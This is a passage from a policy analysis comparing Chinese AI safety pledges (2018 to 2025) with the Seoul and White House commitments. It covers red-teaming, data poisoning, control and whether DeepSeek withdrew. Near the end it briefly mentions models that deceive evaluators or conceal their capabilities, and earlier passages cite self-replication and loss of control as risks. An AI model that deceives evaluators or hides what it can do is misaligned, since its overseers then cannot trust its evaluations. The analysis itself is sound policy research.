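| Development of agents | CAICT with companies, November 2026 | Opinions, May 2026 | Policy first |

The rule or policy came first in seven of the thirteen cases, and the pledge came first in three. The cases are not a random sample, so these proportions can't be generalized to all Chinese conventions. The sample could be biased in either direction. Analysts who trace a regulation backwards tend to notice the pledges that preceded it, while pledges that led to no rule or policy get little attention.

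In the three cases where the pledge came first, the later rule is only loosely linked to it. The 2012 search-engine convention's duty to obey robots.txt never became a general legal requirement in that form. Article 18 of the 2025 regulations requires companies that collect data with automated tools to assess the effect on other services and not to disrupt them, but it does not mention robots.txt. The data-flow conventions matched the later laws mainly on points that had other likely sources.

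The protection of minors better fits the pattern of conventions preceding rules. In September 2025, 40 companies, research institutes and law firms backed a consensus on protecting minors in AI services, according to MLex's *Chinese AI firms, tech giants back ethical norms to protect minors* (2025). Seven months later the authorities published the measures on humanlike AI, and Shanghai officials pressed platforms to verify minors' identities and prevent emotional dependence. But MLex reports that the consensus matched an existing call from Beijing for guardrails, so the companies may have been following the regulators. No known source connects the consensus to the measures.

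Conventions that came after a rule often apply it to a particular trade. In September 2023 eight cloud providers drafted a convention. According to one of them, China Telecom's 天翼云 (2023), it stayed within existing law but set stricter requirements for companies on security management, user data and fair competition. Beijing's market regulator organised the October 2026 convention on online marketing, which etnet's *百度、騰訊等8家互聯網企業簽署自律公約，構建公平有序營銷生態* describes as based on the Advertising Law, the E-Commerce Law and several other laws. It requires platforms to check advertisers' qualifications, keep the electronic records for at least three years, and label advertising made with AI. A company might find such a convention more useful than the statutes because it collects their requirements in one place.

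The July 2023 convention on individually run media accounts mixes this kind of detail with politics. IT Home's *抖音、微博等 16 家平台签约，《首都互联网平台“自媒体”管理行业自律公约》发布* reports that Beijing's branch of CAC guided the local internet association that drafted it. The platforms agree to prioritize high-quality content in their recommendations, answer most user complaints within three working days, share information about accounts that break the rules, and punish those accounts by the same standards. The 2022 provisions already regulated recommendation, but common penalties across sixteen competing platforms went further.

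The June 2026 convention fits the idea of a trial least well, because it seems to function as a rule already. UDN's *大陸發布網路平台新公約 不得推薦「AI生成企業負面內容」* reports that CAC guided major platforms in drafting ten measures against online content that harms companies and entrepreneurs. The platforms must not recommend accounts that specialise in negative information about companies, and must limit the spread of such information when it is AI-generated. They must also keep entrepreneurs' private lives and public quarrels off their trending lists. CAC published the full text on its own WeChat account and said it would keep pressing platforms to carry it out.

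A regulation with the same content would have taken longer. Sheehan describes how CAC's drafts on algorithms and deep synthesis went to its other bureaus, to other ministries, to the public for comment, and then back to the ministries. A convention can avoid these stages, and CAC does not have to defend each clause as law. Platforms that depend on CAC's goodwill may follow the convention anyway, in which case CAC may have little reason to turn such a convention into a rule.

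## AI pledges from 2018 to the 2024 Commitments

Chinese institutions have published conventions on single products and practices, and a smaller number of pledges about AI in general, including the 2024 Commitments. The later pledges are more specific about how a company should organise its safety work. But of the four discussed here, only the oldest, from 2018, mentions machines improving or copying themselves.

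### The Shanghai initiative of 2018

Industry experts and academics presented the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development on 18 September 2018 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), the annual event where CAICT later released the 2025 Framework. *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) reports that the initiative called for risk assessment and security oversight of "critical processes like self-improvement and self-replication of machines". A system that improves itself could become more capable than its developers had prepared for, and one that copies itself to other computers would be hard to switch off.

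The rest of the initiative covered more conventional topics: user privacy, data security, the military abuse of AI, and how to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. No company is reported to have signed it. China Daily quoted a Tencent security manager on the day, but he talked about detecting fraud and sharing technical standards between countries, which were much closer to his company's business than self-replication.

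The unusual clause probably came from researchers. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Scientists still held the idea in March 2024, when Chinese and foreign computer scientists meeting in Beijing named autonomous replication as one of five red lines for AI. The pledges that companies signed did not include that red line.

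### The draft Joint Pledge of 2019

AIIA's draft Joint Pledge of May 2019 looks much more like a traditional self-discipline convention. New America's translation has 18 articles in four chapters. Articles 1 to 4 state general values such as human dignity and fairness, Articles 5 to 9 set out principles for AI systems, Articles 10 to 14 describe what signatories should do, and Articles 15 to 18 deal with procedure.

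Article 5 has the strongest language on control in any of the four texts. AI systems should operate safely and controllably throughout their life cycle, and people must be able to supervise them and take over promptly to avoid the effects of "loss of system control". This could mean that a driver can take the wheel of a self-driving car, or that someone can stop software partway through a task it is doing on a user's behalf.

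The draft also requires testing, but for fewer purposes than the later texts. Under Article 5, signatories are to evaluate a system's safety and potential risks, and make it more robust and harder to tamper with. Under Article 9, they are to test their algorithms continually for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religion. Under Article 11, they are to make principles such as controllability measurable and build the capacity to assess them. CAICT, which certifies AI systems, stood to benefit from Article 11.

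Some of the other promises would have been very hard to keep. Article 6 calls for decisions that signatories can explain, predict, trace and verify. CAICT wrote in its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that it is hard to trace how individual parameters affect the output of a model with hundreds of billions of them. A company that had signed would therefore breach Article 6 with almost any large language model. Article 12 asks signatories to help break "platform monopolies", which would have been awkward for a large platform to promise two years before the antitrust campaign.

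The draft has no procedure for complaints, penalties or withdrawal. Signatories would accept society's supervision and "progressively" build mechanisms to supervise the industry. AIIA would revise and interpret the text.

It is unclear whether AIIA ever finalised the Joint Pledge. The translated draft names no signatories. Singer mentions an earlier AIIA pledge, but he may have meant a final version of this text, the draft itself, or the separate pledge on recommendation algorithms. CAICT's 2026 report begins its account of AI industry self-discipline with the 2024 Commitments. The omission is only weak evidence that the Joint Pledge never took effect, because the report concentrates on recent events.

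### Who wrote and signed the 2024 Commitments

CAICT says it researched, drafted and released the 2024 Commitments through AIIA. In that account, it does not credit any company with drafting or mention a committee, although AIIA has a safety committee that would be the obvious group to handle such a text.

AI safety had become politically important that year. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets domestic goals for several years, called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by an organisation that follows and takes part in Chinese work on AI safety, lists four CAICT reports from September and December 2024 that discuss loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commitments name none of these weapons, though CAICT's drafters almost certainly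 knew about the risk.

The China AI Industry Alliance lists the first 17 signatories by their registered company names. Grouped by their main business, they are:

| Type | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Internet platforms and their affiliates | Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Tencent, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) |
| Start-ups building large language models | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Older AI specialists | Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
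| State telecoms groups | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary |
| Equipment and security companies | Huawei, 360 |

The signatories come from across the industry, from developers of advanced models to companies better known for face recognition or antivirus software. Several had signed earlier pledges, including Baidu, Tencent and 360, which had joined the 2012 search-engine convention.

ByteDance signed only through Volcano Engine, and the text has no clause on affiliates, so the promises may not bind the rest of the group, including whichever company runs its Doubao chatbot. China Telecom also signed through a subsidiary, while China Mobile signed as a group. DeepSeek is easy to miss in the English list because its Chinese name is translated as "DeepQuest".

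Public concern about extreme risks did not predict which companies signed. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the chief executive of Baichuan compared highly advanced AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and the head of Moonshot AI raised the possibility of a model with its own intentions. Neither company was among the 17 initial signatories or the five that joined by July 2025, though they may have had ordinary reasons, such as not being asked.

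### What the six commitments require

#### Safety teams and risk baselines

Commitment I requires each company to name a person responsible for AI safety and set up a specialised team that assesses risks. The company must manage risk throughout development and deployment, with written procedures for identifying and handling problems. An outsider could check most of this by asking for an organisation chart and the procedures.

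The commitment does not specify how senior the responsible person must be, or whether that person can stop a release. This is a practical problem in a large company. CAICT observed in 2026 that one business department usually handles AI safety and struggles to coordinate research, legal and IT staff across the group.

Companies also promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", a vague phrase. The Chinese text of the 2025 Framework, which keeps this clause, describes them as baselines that "fit actual needs" (符合实际需求) but doesn't specify whose needs. A baseline could be a minimum standard that every product must meet, or a level of danger at which the company stops. CAICT's 2026 report allows for both. It recommends security baselines as entry standards for choosing a model, and also uses the term in describing how OpenAI ties safeguards to levels of risk.

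For example, one company might require its chatbot to refuse 95 per cent of a set of banned questions. Another might decide not to release any model that could help someone make a nerve agent. Both would have set a baseline, although the rules address very different dangers. A company could also choose a baseline that its current products already meet.

The promise of "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases has a similar weakness. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run and modify the models. After release, a developer cannot recall the weights or stop users from removing its filters. CAICT acknowledges that simple safeguards on the developer's own servers do not suit open-source models. Under the Commitments, each company decides what would be appropriate instead, including whether to keep some models closed.

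#### Testing before release

Under Commitment II, specialists must red-team a model, or deliberately attack it to find its weaknesses, before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the testing priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A developer of a medical chatbot would presumably test whether it recommends dangerous doses.

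The commitment sets no pass mark and does not require companies to use outside testers or delay a model that fails. It lists fields where a faulty answer could hurt a customer, but omits cyberattacks and weapons. A company could test its model, find a serious problem and release the model anyway without breaking the commitment, unless its own baseline or the law prevented the release.

In April 2024, AIIA and CAICT had already launched an "AI Safety Benchmark" that AIIA could have required companies to use, but the Commitments do not mention it. The benchmark mostly covered content, data security and ethics, with some questions on hazardous chemicals and on whether a model showed hostility to humanity. Companies might have resisted a compulsory test run by the institute that drafted the pledge, though there is no record of such a discussion.

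Many signatories were already testing models because regulators required it. Developers of public chatbots and image generators must register them with the government, and registration involves a safety assessment based on a bank of questions. Regulators also get access to the model before launch so they can check it themselves. According to Concordia AI, developers had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024. This process concentrates on prohibited content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Commitment II could add to it by covering models that a company does not offer to the public as a service, and updates that would not trigger a new registration.

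#### Data and infrastructure

Commitments III and IV come closest to ordinary computer security. Companies promise to look for data poisoning, where someone plants false or malicious material in training data, and to deal with it promptly. They also promise to encrypt operational data and restrict access to it, so that a model does not reveal business secrets or users' uploaded files. For instance, if a company connects a chatbot to its internal files, an employee should not be able to learn a colleague's salary by asking the chatbot.

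Signatories commit to monitoring the hardware and software infrastructure that runs their systems, carrying out regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), and preparing for incidents. An incident plan must include emergency procedures, clear responsibilities and improvements afterwards. The commitments do not specify how often to test, but these duties are still easier to verify than a promise to set realistic baselines.

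CAICT's 2026 report gives examples of what signatories do in this area. iFlytek inspects the code of its training platform and other systems for security flaws. A Tencent laboratory built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for known vulnerabilities. Companies that sell cloud or software services have good commercial reasons to do such work, so these examples do not show that the Commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

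#### Transparency and frontier research

Commitment V is much less demanding than Article 6 of the 2019 draft. Companies describe their safety measures and their models' capabilities, uses and limitations, rather than explaining individual decisions. They can use model documentation or a service agreement to warn the public about risks. Developers of language models can keep this promise, but a few general sentences in the terms of service might be enough to meet it, and nothing requires a company to publish its test results.

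In Commitment VI, companies promise to assess the risks of new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied intelligence (mostly robots). They also promise to share their findings openly. Concordia AI considers this section notably close to international priorities.

Commitment VI is also the only part of the 2024 Commitments that mentions control, and its wording is much weaker than that of the 2019 draft. Article 5 of the draft would have required developers to make sure that people could take over a system, while Commitment VI only commits them to studying whether parts of new systems might be uncontrollable.

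The 2024 Commitments contain no deadline, complaints procedure, penalty or rule on withdrawal. Signatories accept the "oversight of all stakeholders", but the document gives no stakeholder a specific power. In this respect it is looser than the 2002 internet pledge, which allowed ISC to investigate and expel companies. However, it is more specific than the Joint Pledge about the staff and procedures a company should have.

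### What changed in the 2025 Framework

CAICT presented the expanded version at WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another institute under MIIT. The text in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) compares with the earlier version as follows.

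| Part | 2024 Commitments | 2025 Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | AIIA | Members of CnAISDA, with CAICT leading |
| I to V | Teams, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency | Same duties, with small changes to the English |
| VI | Research into bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements, especially in agents and robots | Research, plus assessing misuse in frontier fields and preventing it in high-risk scenarios |
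| VII | None | International exchange, public education and skills training |
| Signatories | 17 at release | No list in the published text |

The sixth commitment changed most. Companies now commit to preventing potential misuse in "high-risk scenarios" as well as studying it. The text does not define these scenarios. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, may have had chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in mind, since he warned at the same session that advanced AI could be misused for them. But a company could equally interpret "high-risk" to mean financial fraud.

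The revision also removed the references to agents, robots and uncontrollable elements. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about the conference, describes the overall change as slightly more focus on frontier safety. That description is fair for misuse, where a person uses a system to cause harm, but the new version is weaker than the old one on loss of control, where a system escapes human direction.

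At WAIC's main forum, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond what humans can predict and control. The Shanghai initiative had included a similar concern about self-improvement at the same conference seven years earlier, but the Framework does not address it.

The new seventh commitment calls for companies to join international dialogues on AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It also covers public education, skills training and helping to narrow the "intelligence divide" between those who benefit from AI and those who don't. These three goals have little to do with preventing accidents or misuse. The 2019 draft included similar promises of public education, retraining for workers replaced by AI and a narrower "intelligence gap". Such phrases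 are common in Chinese policy documents, so the drafters need not have taken them from the 2019 text.

### From an industry alliance to a research network

Unlike AIIA, the Framework's new sponsor, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries. It was launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. In Chinese it is called a research network, which is more accurate than "association" because it consists of existing institutions such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT.

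Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions and that it was not set up to test models itself. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025), by the same three researchers, reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. Its exact relationship with the government is unclear, although an official of China's state planning agency said at the July session that several institutions had founded it with government support.

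The change of sponsor also changed who was making the promise. The "we" in the 2024 preamble could only refer to the companies that signed. The Framework states that members of CnAISDA launch it through "industry self-discipline", but those members are mainly universities and research institutes. Most of them do not sell AI services, so commitments on service agreements or user data make sense only if companies adopt them.

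The preamble also differs between the Chinese version, where self-discipline is a key to gaining society's trust (社会信任), and the English version, which refers to the trust of "the international community". The 2024 English text had already referred to the global community. CAICT was in charge of the practical work throughout.

### The disclosures of 2025

CAICT began collecting information from signatories about their safety practices in March 2025, three months after the signing. It published the results that July on a website it runs with AIIA. CAICT reports that 18 companies took part and that the site describes 43 practices under the six original commitments. The practices include safety team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency arrangements.

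This was more public follow-up than most self-discipline conventions have received. If CAICT collected the baselines in enough detail, it could also solve part of the problem with Commitment I, because outsiders could then compare what different companies consider realistic.

Concordia AI describes the published material as short summaries of common practices, "relatively generic" and without detailed insight into individual companies. For instance, readers can learn that signatories have red teams, but not what a particular team found or whether a finding ever delayed a release. Concordia AI works with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of CnAISDA's members, so it had no obvious reason to judge the material harshly.

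The website also showed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the equipment maker ZTE. None of them mainly develops large language models. Their addition made the list look more like an industry-wide convention, covering companies that put AI into phones and networks as well as those that build it.

The newcomers brought the number of signatories to 22, so at least four did not contribute to the disclosures, though CAICT does not say which. CAICT still gave the total as 22 in its January 2026 report, which suggests that nobody had joined or left in the six months since.

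The disclosures are self-reported, and CAICT has acknowledged that they need checking. In July 2025 it said it would work with "signing companies" (签署企业) on further disclosure and on testing. Its report six months later still described testing as a future step, perhaps through controlled trials or cooperation with third parties. Testing would help establish whether the disclosures were true and whether the measures worked.

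CAICT has the technical means to start. Its AI safety benchmark involves more than 30 organisations and over a million test items, and in 2025 it expanded the framework to cover frontier risks. In its tests, language models gave false or unfaithful answers at least 10 per cent of the time. However, CAICT says the industry has not agreed on what to test or how, which makes results from different institutions hard to compare. Checking a company's disclosure would be harder still, because a good benchmark score does not prove that the company has a functioning safety team.

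CAICT's report does not indicate that there was a revised set of commitments in 2026. CAICT's next prominent pledge, the November convention on AI agents, returned to a subject that the Framework had dropped from its sixth commitment. The convention's circuit breaker is more concrete than anything on control in the 2024 text.

### Did DeepSeek drop out?

DeepSeek's signature attracted attention abroad from the start. In January 2025, as the company's new model was making headlines, Singer singled out DeepSeek from the 17 signatories in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That October, Elmgren and colleagues, including Singer, wrote that some key companies, "notably including DeepSeek", were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". They did not say that DeepSeek had withdrawn, but a reader could easily infer that it had.

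A comment beneath the article called it "highly misleading". The commenter said the supposed second round was only AIIA's plan for follow-up work, which companies had not yet signed because it described future tasks. The commenter added that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed in July how they were carrying out the original promises.

The published Framework supports the commenter on the main point, because it has no list of company signatures and names CnAISDA's members as its launchers. The article does not name any companies that signed a second round, so it identifies no group that DeepSeek was missing from. In January 2026, CAICT counted signatories for the 2024 Commitments and described the Framework only as a document that it had led others in releasing.

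The numbers also make it unlikely that DeepSeek withdrew. The July website showed five companies joining the original 17, and CAICT gave a total of 22 in both July and January. If DeepSeek had left between those dates, another company would have had to replace it to keep the total at 22.

The reply is less convincing in calling the Framework a work plan, because the Framework repeats the original promises almost word for word and adds new ones, and its preamble calls it a code of conduct. CAICT's reference to "signing companies" in its announcement is also ambiguous. CAICT probably meant the companies that signed in 2024, since it was discussing how they would put the Framework into practice, but a reader could reasonably have concluded that companies had signed the new text.

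The claim about DeepSeek's disclosure is harder to confirm. CAICT reported that 18 companies disclosed their practices, but it did not name them, and the summaries on the website reveal little about individual companies. DeepSeek could be one of the 18, as the commenter says, or one of the signatories that did not take part. Whether it disclosed its practices would be a better test of its attitude than its absence from the Framework, because CAICT asked signatories for information, but there is no evidence that it asked any of them to sign again.

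## Where the wording of the 2024 Commitments came from

The wording of the 2024 Commitments has both foreign and Chinese sources. The clauses on red-teaming, transparency and research resemble promises AI developers had already made to Western governments. The preamble and the clauses on data and infrastructure are closer to Chinese standards and policy documents. The resemblance to the Seoul text is not entirely specific to Seoul, because that text took much of its own wording from the White House.

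### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text covers only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Each company was to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to show how it kept its promises.

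Thresholds are the core of the text. Under paragraph II, a company sets out the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It should explain how it chose this point, give examples, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. A threshold can refer to a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, or the safeguards in place, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

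Under paragraphs III and IV, the company describes how it will keep risks below its thresholds, and it continues to develop or deploy a model only if it judges the remaining risk low enough. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If tests show that a new model has this ability, the company may add filters, restrict access and test again. If the safeguards still fail, the company has promised not to release the model and may have to stop developing it.

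The promise lets each company set its own thresholds and judge its own models, but it attracted more attention than the rest of the text. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* listed it among the main points and stressed that it covered companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio praised it in particular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

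### The White House text behind Seoul

The US government had obtained its own set of promises a year earlier. Seven companies made them in July 2023 and eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has eight points. A company agrees to:

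1. have its own staff and outsiders red-team its models
2. work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect the weights of unreleased models
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. report its models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and discrimination
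8. develop AI that helps to address society's greatest challenges

Those of these promises that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than the company's best one at the time. The first and most detailed promise names biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, and a model's ability to copy itself. If testers found one of these abilities, the company would have to publish something about its tests, as far as it could do so responsibly, but the text does not require it to stop.

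All eight points reappear in the preamble of the Seoul text as "current best practices", in the same order and nearly the same words. For example, both texts include "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Infosecurity Magazine reported at the time that the Seoul text built on the American commitments, among others. The Seoul text mainly added the thresholds, the published frameworks and the promise to halt.

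### Singer's case for Seoul

Singer argued that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, pointing out that both documents describe themselves as voluntary industry efforts and promise red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal safety structures. Both also call for more research on risks and for AI that helps solve global problems.

He saw this as part of a pattern. In his account, China often prepares to join an international effort by launching a domestic project in the Communist Party's language, because an idea needs Chinese roots to remain legitimate at home. His example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain.

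Singer also conceded some differences between the two texts. In the Chinese text, companies commit to more on data and infrastructure security, and there is a line on open-source releases, where Chinese developers are especially competitive. The Seoul text is fundamentally about red lines and what a company does when it reaches one.

Elmgren and colleagues also wrote that the Chinese promises "closely mirror" those from Seoul, but Singer was one of the three authors, so this is hardly an independent view. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) is more independent and more cautious. It found similarities in transparency and basic safety research, but noted that the Seoul commitments put more weight on defining thresholds.

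### The six commitments clause by clause

Singer compared the Chinese text with the Seoul commitments. A fairer comparison would also include the White House text and earlier Chinese documents, because a phrase that appears in all of them could have come from any of them. The most useful Chinese document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in September 2024, three months before the Commitments. AIIA had also released an "AI risk management system" in December 2023 and a safety benchmark in April 2024.

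In the table, "same wording" means the texts share a distinctive term or list, allowing for differences in translation. "Same idea" means the texts call for similar conduct in different words.

| 2024 Commitments | Seoul | White House | Earlier Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams, risk baselines | Same idea: assign roles and resources, assess risks across the life cycle | Same idea: empower trust and safety teams | Same idea: AIIA's risk management system; control throughout the life cycle in the 2019 draft pledge |
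| II. Red-teaming before release | Same wording: red-teaming | Same wording: red-teaming | Same idea: AIIA's benchmark; state checks before launch |
| III. Training and operational data | None | Same idea, for privacy only | Same wording: TC260 on data poisoning and business secrets |
| IV. Infrastructure | Same idea: protect unreleased weights | Same idea: protect weights, reward reports of flaws | Same idea: TC260 on secure computing platforms and repairs |
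| V. Transparency | Same wording: capabilities, limitations, suitable uses | Same wording: the same list | Same idea: TC260 on disclosing capacities, uses and risks |
| VI. Frontier research | Same wording: develop and deploy AI to address "the world's greatest challenges" | Same wording: "society's greatest challenges"; bias and discrimination | Same wording: TC260 on "AI for good", bias and discrimination |

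The Seoul and White House columns agree on every "same wording" entry. The table therefore supports Singer's view that the drafters used foreign material, but it cannot show that the material was Seoul's. Where the two texts differ slightly, the White House text is closer to the 2024 Commitments. Commitment VI refers to challenges faced by "society" and mentions bias and discrimination. The White House text does both, while the Seoul text changed "society's" to "the world's" and does not mention bias.

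Commitment I, by contrast, is closer to the Seoul commitments, which cover assigning responsibilities and managing risk throughout a model's life more fully than the White House commitments do. But AIIA had published an AI risk management system five months before Seoul, so the drafters could have used their own work.

The order of the clauses offers a little more evidence. Commitments II, IV, V and VI roughly match points 1, 3–4, 6 and 7–8 of the American list, in the same order. Four items in random order would match about 4 per cent of the time (1 in 24), but that figure overstates the evidence because it is natural to start with testing and finish with research. Seoul kept the American sequence, so the order does not help show which of the two is the more likely source.

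Two of the American points have no real counterpart in the Chinese text. One is sharing risk information between companies and governments, although Commitment VI promises to publish research. The other is marking AI-generated content, which the drafters may have left out because regulators were already dealing with it. TC260 had called for standards and regulations on labeling AI output.

### Red-teaming

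The idea of testing a model before release could have come from within China. The draft Joint Pledge of 2019 already called for companies to evaluate their systems' safety, and Chinese regulators tested public chatbots before launch. Red-teaming is a more specific method of testing.

The Chinese version of the 2025 Framework, which keeps this commitment almost unchanged, uses the term 红队测试, literally "red-team testing". The match with the Seoul and White House texts therefore does not depend on a translator's choice of words.

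However, the term "red team" had reached CAICT by more than one route. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance published in the same month as the Commitments, describes a red team that imitates real attackers and a blue team that defends against them. The red team scans source code for weaknesses and back doors, and feeds the model inputs meant to mislead it. These terms come from computer security, which used red teams long before anyone applied them to language models. The report also mentions a Singaporean toolkit from May 2024 that combines red-teaming with benchmark tests.

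Red-teaming also has a different purpose in the Chinese text. The White House asked testers to check whether models could help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, and the Seoul commitments covered "severe and novel threats". Commitment II of the Chinese text gives priority to general abilities and commercial fields. A red team following the Seoul commitments might try to obtain instructions for a nerve agent, while one following the Chinese text could test whether a legal chatbot invents court cases.

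Both Western texts also ask for "internal and external" red-teaming, while Commitment II requires only specialists, who need not come from outside the company. The drafters probably took the method from international practice, directly or through computer security, and chose their own subjects to suit companies that sell AI to Chinese industries.

### Data security

Commitment III, which has no equivalent in the Seoul text, protects the data that goes into a model and the files that customers entrust to it. The Seoul and White House texts both call for protecting a model's weights, which are the developer's own property, from thieves and disloyal employees. A company could keep the Seoul promise on weights and still let a chatbot reveal one customer's documents to another. The White House text mentions privacy, but mainly as a subject for research.

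The closest wording is in TC260's framework, which warns that attackers can poison training data and so reduce a model's "accuracy and reliability". Commitment III promises to deal with data poisoning and ensure the "accuracy and reliability" of training data. The framework also lists leaks through unauthorised access and the loss of business secrets, both of which appear in the commitment.

Chinese law was moving in the same direction. The training data duty in the Network Data Security Management Regulations took effect on 1 January 2025. Concordia AI dates the signing of the Commitments to 24 December, eight days earlier. Little in Commitment III would have surprised companies preparing for the regulations.

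Even this clause is partly foreign in origin, since "data poisoning" is an international term and CAICT's December report cites a January 2024 American government study that covers it. But the drafters could have taken the term from a Chinese standards committee, which had already adopted it and grouped it with the same concerns.

The preamble has even clearer Chinese roots. Its phrase "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" nearly matches a line that CAICT's report quotes from the Global AI Governance Initiative (难以预知的各种风险和复杂挑战). The report's preface, like the opening of the Commitments, says that technology releases dividends while bringing risks. The report's first chapter pairs agents with embodied intelligence as fields moving faster than safety work, and Commitment VI uses the same two examples. One would expect these parallels if CAICT staff wrote the text in their usual style,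 and they fit Singer's description of foreign ideas in domestic language.

### The missing thresholds and the promise to halt

The Chinese text omits the two provisions that most distinguish the Seoul commitments from earlier pledges. Under those provisions, companies agree to say which risks would be intolerable and to stop if they cannot reduce those risks. The nearest phrase in the Chinese text is "realistic safety risk baselines" in Commitment I.

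CAICT's drafters cannot have overlooked these parts of the Seoul text. CAICT's December report says that the Seoul companies promised to set "risk thresholds" (风险阈值) and pause development and deployment when risks were too great. It uses a different term, "risk baselines" (风险基线), for what developers test their models against in the Singaporean toolkit. The Chinese version of the 2025 Framework also uses 基线 (baseline). The drafters therefore had a word for Seoul's thresholds but chose one that their colleagues associated with routine testing.

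Singer attributed the omission to China's desire for AI to raise growth and its government's effort to show, after the crackdown of the early 2020s, that it would not overregulate technology. Red lines could have looked too restrictive. This is plausible, but Chinese policy circles did discuss thresholds. Three months before the Commitments, TC260 had proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reached a certain threshold. Two months after them, CnAISDA's founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic risks, as Elmgren and colleagues report. Neither text called for companies to stop anything, so Singer's explanation accounts better for the lack of a promise to halt than for the lack of thresholds in general.

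In its December report, CAICT also advised companies to first consider delaying or cancelling deployment if a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular use and they could not reduce it soon. This is weaker than Seoul's promise because it covers deployment but not development, and it treats the decision as a matter of costs and benefits. It is also advice to individual organisations, and a joint public promise to halt would have been much more awkward for a company that later wanted to go ahead.

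Another possible explanation is that the state already decides whether a chatbot may launch. Concordia AI compares China's filing process for generative AI to a licensing regime. A company's promise not to launch adds less where regulators can already refuse the launch. But the filing process checks the content of public services, so it does not explain why companies made no promise about models they were still training, or about dangers such as help with weapons.

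The choice of signatories may have mattered more than either explanation suggests. The Seoul commitments apply only to the most advanced general-purpose models, while AIIA wanted one text for language-model developers, telecoms operators, a face-recognition company and an antivirus firm. A threshold for help with biological weapons would have had little relevance to several of them, but a vaguer "baseline" could suit them all. This does not fully explain the omission, since the Seoul signatories also included Samsung and IBM, and AIIA could have written a clause for large models only, as it did on testing.

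There is no public record of why the drafters chose as they did. Singer's explanation and the mixed list of signatories are compatible, and together they explain the text better than the filing process does. Some signs suggest that CAICT hoped companies would go further on their own. According to Concordia AI, when CAICT asked signatories for details of their safety work by 15 March 2025, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both company frameworks of the kind called for at Seoul. But CAICT encouraged signatories to share their methods of evaluating risk, which is a smaller request than asking them to set a threshold with consequences.

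Later Chinese texts have not filled the gap. The 2025 Framework includes a promise to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios but sets no threshold for them. The circuit breaker in the November 2026 convention on agents does not stop a company from building an agent. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the latest version of the state's own framework also imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capabilities, though it describes models that deceive evaluators or conceal what they can do, as The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports.

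### What shared wording can prove

Shared wording is good evidence of copying only if the two texts are unlikely to share it for other reasons. By December 2024, that condition was hard to meet. The White House promises had been public for more than a year. CAICT's report describes them too, and counts sixteen corporate signatories as of November 2024. It also discusses American, Singaporean and international standards on managing AI risk. A drafter who had read this material but not the Seoul text could have written something close to Commitments II, V and VI.

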